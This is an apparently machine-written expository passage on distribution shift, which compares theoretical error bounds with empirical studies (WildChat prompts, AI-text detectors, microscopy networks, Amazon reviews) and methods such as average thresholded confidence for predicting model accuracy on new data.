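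Unlike total variation, S can be estimated from unlabelled samples, but the estimate needs a margin for sampling error. With m inputs from each distribution and a 95 percent guarantee, the margin in the theorem is 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln 40)/m), where v is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. With a million inputs from each distribution, the margin is 0.02 for the length filters (v = 1) and 0.60 for linear classifiers on embeddings of 768 numbers (v = 769). Whole neural networks are even more flexible, so the bound is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

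### Labels that change while the inputs stay the same

The bound contains λ because a pure concept shift leaves every measure of the inputs unchanged. Suppose a filter sorts 95 of 100 new messages correctly. Swapping the labels of the 5 messages it got wrong would raise its accuracy to 100 percent, and swapping the labels of the other 95 instead would lower it to zero. The messages are the same in each case, so no formula based on them alone could predict the accuracy in every case.

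If P and Q contain the same messages but every label is swapped, S is zero. Any classifier that is right about a message in P is wrong about it in Q, so its two error rates add up to 1. This makes λ equal to 1, and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate on the test distribution. Calculating λ would require labels from the test distribution, but Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small in problems where one classifier could do well on both distributions.

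Smaller changes in the rule raise the basic guarantee's limit on the increase in error. If the owner of the mailbox also stops wanting newsletters, the rule changes for 25 percent of the old mail and 30 percent of the new. The error rate can then rise by as much as the total variation distance plus the smaller of these shares, or 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, of which only the 0.30 can be measured from the inputs.

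### User prompts over time, between groups and between regions

These guarantees limit only the worst case. In their study of chatbot prompts, Seegmiller and Preum also tested how closely measured shift is related to lost performance in practice, using a framework they call LENS. They took 479,000 English prompts and the responses of OpenAI's models from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They created 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different periods, groups of users or regions. They grouped users by how early they had started using the chatbot and how many prompts they sent a day. The regions were nine cities and states, such as Tokyo, Paris and California.

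They fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 training sets, which made 81 models. Each model then competed against a rival with the same base model, fine-tuned on the same kind of prompts as the test. Both answered 100 test prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. The averages were as follows:

| Test prompts | Settings | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
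|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Other user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Other regions | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random splits | – | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

A lower score on MAUVE or the Δ-score means a larger shift. By both measures, prompts from other user groups had shifted less than prompts from later months, yet models tested on other groups lost about twice as often. Prompts from other regions had shifted far more than those from other groups, but the loss rates were nearly the same. Neither measure would have predicted the order of the loss rates. By BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two sets of text share, user groups were also closest to the random splits.

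Part of the contradiction comes from the choice of rival models. In the tests over time, the rival was trained on prompts from every month up to and including the test month. When a model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on month 7, about half of its rival's training prompts also came from months 0 to 3 and only about an eighth came from month 7, so the two models should have been fairly similar. In the other tests, the rival was trained only on prompts from the group or region in the test. The 44 percent loss rate may therefore understate the harm from the passage of time compared with the harm from a change of group or region.

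A loss rate also measures how often a model loses, not how much worse its answers are. Two equally good models that tied 16 percent of the time would each lose 42 percent of comparisons, so 44 percent is close to parity. A rival with a small but consistent advantage could produce a loss rate of 88 percent. The random splits give a baseline for the shift measures but not for the loss rates, so it is unclear how often a model would lose to a rival trained on a different random sample of the same prompts.

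Surprisingly, models with the same base won only 1 or 2 percent of comparisons after fine-tuning on at most 10,000 different prompts. Repetition may partly explain this. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. The rival may therefore have trained on near-copies of some test prompts, even though no prompt appeared in both sets. Its advantage would then depend on the few nearest training examples, which MAUVE and the Δ-score hardly reflect.

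The measures predicted losses better within one type of shift. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell and the model lost more often. Among regions, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo had an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54 with prompts from California, and it lost 77 percent of the time, compared with an average of 88 percent. But the average MAUVE for later months was also 0.54, and models lost only 44 percent of the time there. A threshold set for one type of shift would therefore be misleading for another, at least when performance is measured by how often a model loses to these rivals.

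Perplexity was the least informative measure. On the scale Seegmiller and Preum use, it averaged 0.0086 for random splits, 0.0100 for later months, 0.0186 for other regions and 0.0075 for other user groups, which makes the other user groups look slightly more familiar than random prompts. The variation within each type of shift was about as large as these differences. They suggest that the models' broad pretraining makes most prompts easy to predict, though it evidently did not make the fine-tuned models equally good at answering them.

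### When the closest sources do the most harm

Measured distance can even have the wrong relationship with lost performance. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, studied detectors trained to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from people's answers. They tested the detectors on text from five other language models and measured how far that text was from ChatGPT's. For the distances, they took embeddings from a DeBERTa model, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a normal distribution to each source. The results for a detector based on BERT were as follows:

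| Source of the text | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.033 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.11 | 0.82 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.02 | 0.81 | 0.023 |

The two Qwen models were the closest to ChatGPT by both measures and caused the largest drops. A DistilBERT detector also had its largest drops on the Qwen models, losing 0.085 and 0.080, compared with 0.009 on Llama-2-13B.

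Suppose human text lies around 0 on some scale, ChatGPT's text lies around 10, and the detector labels everything above 5 as machine-written. A new source around 14 is 4 units from ChatGPT and even easier to detect. A source around 7 is only 3 units away, but the detector will miss more of its text. For this task, the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, because the detector tends to miss machine text that resembles human text.

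The evidence for a general reversal is weak, however. Baidya and colleagues computed six rank correlations between distance and AUROC drop, using three distances on two sets of questions. All six were negative, between −0.30 and −0.44, but only one was significant at the 5 percent level, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. Each correlation is also based on only five sources, since all the detectors share the same distances. By contrast, a detector based on DeBERTa did better on the new sources than on ChatGPT's text, and it improved most on the closest source, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The results are good evidence that a short distance does not guarantee a small drop in AUROC, but they do not show that the drop is usually larger at short distances than at long ones.

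The subject of the questions often affected detection performance more than the source of the answers did. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the DeBERTa detector's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 whichever language model had written the answers. The distances compare only machine-written texts, so they don't measure changes in the human-written texts that the detector also has to recognise.

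### A measure built from the physics of a microscope

Prediction can work much better when researchers know exactly what has changed. In *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025) trained over 12,000 networks to outline nanoparticles in electron microscope images. They simulated the images, so they knew the correct outlines and could control the lens settings.

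Instead of comparing the images, they compared the microscope's contrast transfer functions. Such a function gives the strength T(q) with which the microscope carries detail of each fineness q from the sample to the image. The overlap between training settings T and test settings T′ is

σ = ∫ |T(q)| |T′(q)| dq / ∫ |T(q)|² dq

As a simplified case, suppose there is only coarse and fine detail. The training settings carry these with strengths of 1 and 0.5, and the test settings carry both with a strength of 0.1. The overlap is then (0.1 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.12. Swapping the training and test settings gives 0.15/0.02 = 7.5. A second measure, Δε, compares the total information in the two sets of images and is negative if the test images carry less.

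In 72,864 tests of networks trained on randomly chosen settings, the loss changed smoothly with these two measures. It hardly rose when the overlap was close to 1 and Δε was small, but it rose as the overlap fell or when the test images carried much less information than the training images. When the test images carried much more, networks could do better than on their own training settings. A symmetric distance cannot reflect this dependence on the direction of the shift. For example, networks trained on nearly featureless images taken at zero defocus did better at other focus settings, while networks trained at other settings usually did worst at zero defocus.

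KL divergence was less useful. Rangel DaCosta and Scott trained a classifier to tell each pair of datasets apart, reduced its internal features to eight dimensions and applied Pérez-Cruz's nearest-neighbour estimator. The divergence was high when the test settings carried less information than the training settings and overlapped little with them, but also when they carried more information and overlapped strongly. Networks tend to get worse in the first case and may improve in the second, so the divergence does not indicate whether performance will improve or get worse. The paper is inconsistent about whether the divergence predicts the size of the change. In the main text, Rangel DaCosta and Scott report a moderate correlation between large divergences and large changes in performance, but in the supplement they write that the divergence does not seem to predict either the size or the direction.

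When the atomic structure of the particles changed instead of the lens settings, performance did not vary smoothly with the physical measures, even after Rangel DaCosta and Scott adapted them to include structural information. The researchers conclude that they need another way to describe such shifts. The measures' success with lens settings also depended on simulated data, a known transfer function and a single task.

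### Ranking errors and predicting accuracy

A score may identify which inputs a model will get wrong but still be bad at predicting how many it will get wrong. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on other product categories or later years. They also trained it on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentence pairs from other sources.

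For each score, a logistic regression fitted only on labelled examples from the training domain predicts the probability of a correct answer in the new domain. The AUROC below is the chance that a correctly answered example gets a higher predicted probability than a wrongly answered one. The predicted accuracy on a whole dataset is the average of its examples' predicted probabilities. The "error" columns give the error of this prediction as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy does not change, so anything above 100 percent is worse than not measuring the shift.

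| Score | Other categories: AUROC | Error | Later years: AUROC | Error | Other sources: AUROC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, fine-tuned model | 0.822 | 82% | 0.834 | 237% | 0.683 | 142% |
| Cosine distance, original model | 0.558 | 94% | 0.559 | 92% | 0.508 | 108% |
| Difference in word frequencies | 0.517 | 98% | 0.528 | 106% | 0.503 | 119% |
| Vocabulary, structure and meaning | 0.601 | 52% | 0.596 | 85% | 0.531 | 81% |

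Cosine distance in the fine-tuned model ranked individual examples far better than the other measures did, but it was far worse at predicting accuracy for two of the three kinds of shift. In one case, a model trained on telephone conversations fell from 87.9 to 84.1 percent accuracy on fiction. The distance had an AUROC of 0.702 for ranking examples, but its prediction of accuracy was off by 7.2 points.

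This is possible because AUROC depends only on ranks. If every review from a later year lay slightly further from the training data but was no harder to classify, the ranking would stay the same, while the regression would lower every predicted probability. The good ranking may come partly from the task. Fine-tuning separates positive from negative reviews, so an ambiguous review may end up between them, far from most training reviews and close to the classifier's decision boundary.

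The last row of the table combines three scores that Chang and colleagues designed. They measure how rare a text's nouns, verbs and other content words are in the training data, how unusual its sequence of parts of speech is, and how much the meanings of its words have shifted. Together, the scores gave the most reliable predictions of accuracy, but their AUROCs were too low for them to be of much use for single texts.

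All these percentages refer to very small errors. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.0 points across categories, 0.2 across years and 1.8 across sources, and sometimes it rose. For the later years, predicting no change gave an error of about 0.6 points, so an error of 237 percent is about 1.4 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the difference between ranking and prediction than about how well these scores would predict a serious failure.

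### Predicting accuracy from a model's outputs

Other methods predict accuracy from the model's answers to unlabelled test inputs, rather than from the distance between those inputs and the training data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares several of them. The simplest is average confidence. If a classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 0.85, the method predicts 85 percent accuracy. This works only if the probabilities are still accurate on the new data, but networks are often overconfident there.

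Another method trains two networks on the same data with different random starting points and uses the share of inputs on which they agree as the predicted accuracy. This can overestimate accuracy if the networks make the same mistakes, because it counts a shared mistake as a correct answer.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out labelled data from the training distribution.
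2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of these inputs exceeds.
3. Predict that accuracy on the new data equals the share of new inputs above this threshold.

For example, if the model gets 92 percent of 1,000 held-out messages right, the threshold is the confidence level that 920 of them exceed. If 850 of 1,000 new messages exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 85 percent. The confidences don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as the share of new messages above the threshold matches the model's accuracy on them.

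The table below gives the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points. Garg and colleagues first adjusted the confidences on held-out data from the training distribution. The last column uses the entropy of the model's output probabilities as the measure of confidence. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from ImageNet. "New kinds" means that the test images show varieties absent from training, such as a new breed within the class "dog".

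| Data | Average confidence | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row. An error of one to three points is small enough for many purposes, but the error was much larger for new kinds of object, where a warning matters most.

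One way to try to correct such errors is to learn how a score relates to accuracy on shifted datasets that have labels. Garg and colleagues tried this on Living-17, using the fall in average confidence as the score. They fitted a line to altered and newly collected images of familiar kinds, then applied it to new kinds. The average error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had an error of only 10.2 points and required no labels from shifted data. The relationship between the score and accuracy differed between the two types of shift.

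### What any such method has to assume

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid these failures in general. Even someone who knows the whole training distribution P(x, y) and the distribution of new inputs Q(x) cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without further assumptions that fix Q(y | x), which describes how labels depend on inputs there. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data. Using a model's outputs does not avoid the problem, because they depend only on the inputs.

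The spam filter shows how much depends on the assumption. In the training mail, 20 percent of messages were spam, and the word "prize" occurred in 30 percent of spam and 5 percent of wanted mail. A simple filter that marks a message as spam if it contains "prize" is right 82 percent of the time. Suppose the share of messages containing the word then doubles from 10 to 20 percent:

- Under covariate shift, the probability of spam given the word stays at 60 percent. The filter's accuracy falls slightly, to 80 percent.
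- Under label shift, the word is as common within each class as before, so spam must have risen to 60 percent of the mail. The filter now misses much more spam, and its accuracy falls to 56 percent.

The filter receives the same inputs and gives the same answers in both cases, so any method that correctly predicts 80 percent in one must be wrong by 24 points in the other. The total variation distance between the old and new inputs is only 0.10, but the drop under label shift is 26 points. The basic guarantee does not cover this drop, because label shift changes the probability of spam given the word.

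If one of these assumptions is known to hold, reweighting labelled training examples gives an estimate of accuracy on the new data. For covariate shift, each example gets the weight Q(x)/P(x). In the mailbox with three categories, the weights are 0.57 for letters, 1.2 for newsletters and 6 for work mail. The weighted error rate of the realistic filter is then 7.6 percent, which matches its actual error rate on the new data. Reweighting also requires the training data to include every kind of input in the new data, since no weight can make up for a missing category.

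Thresholded confidence assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one that only tends to accompany the right label, as long as only the second feature's link to the label changes. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks, the method can underestimate the error rate.

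A small labelled sample can often be used to distinguish between the possibilities. With 100 randomly chosen, correctly labelled new messages, the standard error of the filter's measured accuracy is 4 or 5 points, which is usually small enough to tell 80 percent from 56 percent.
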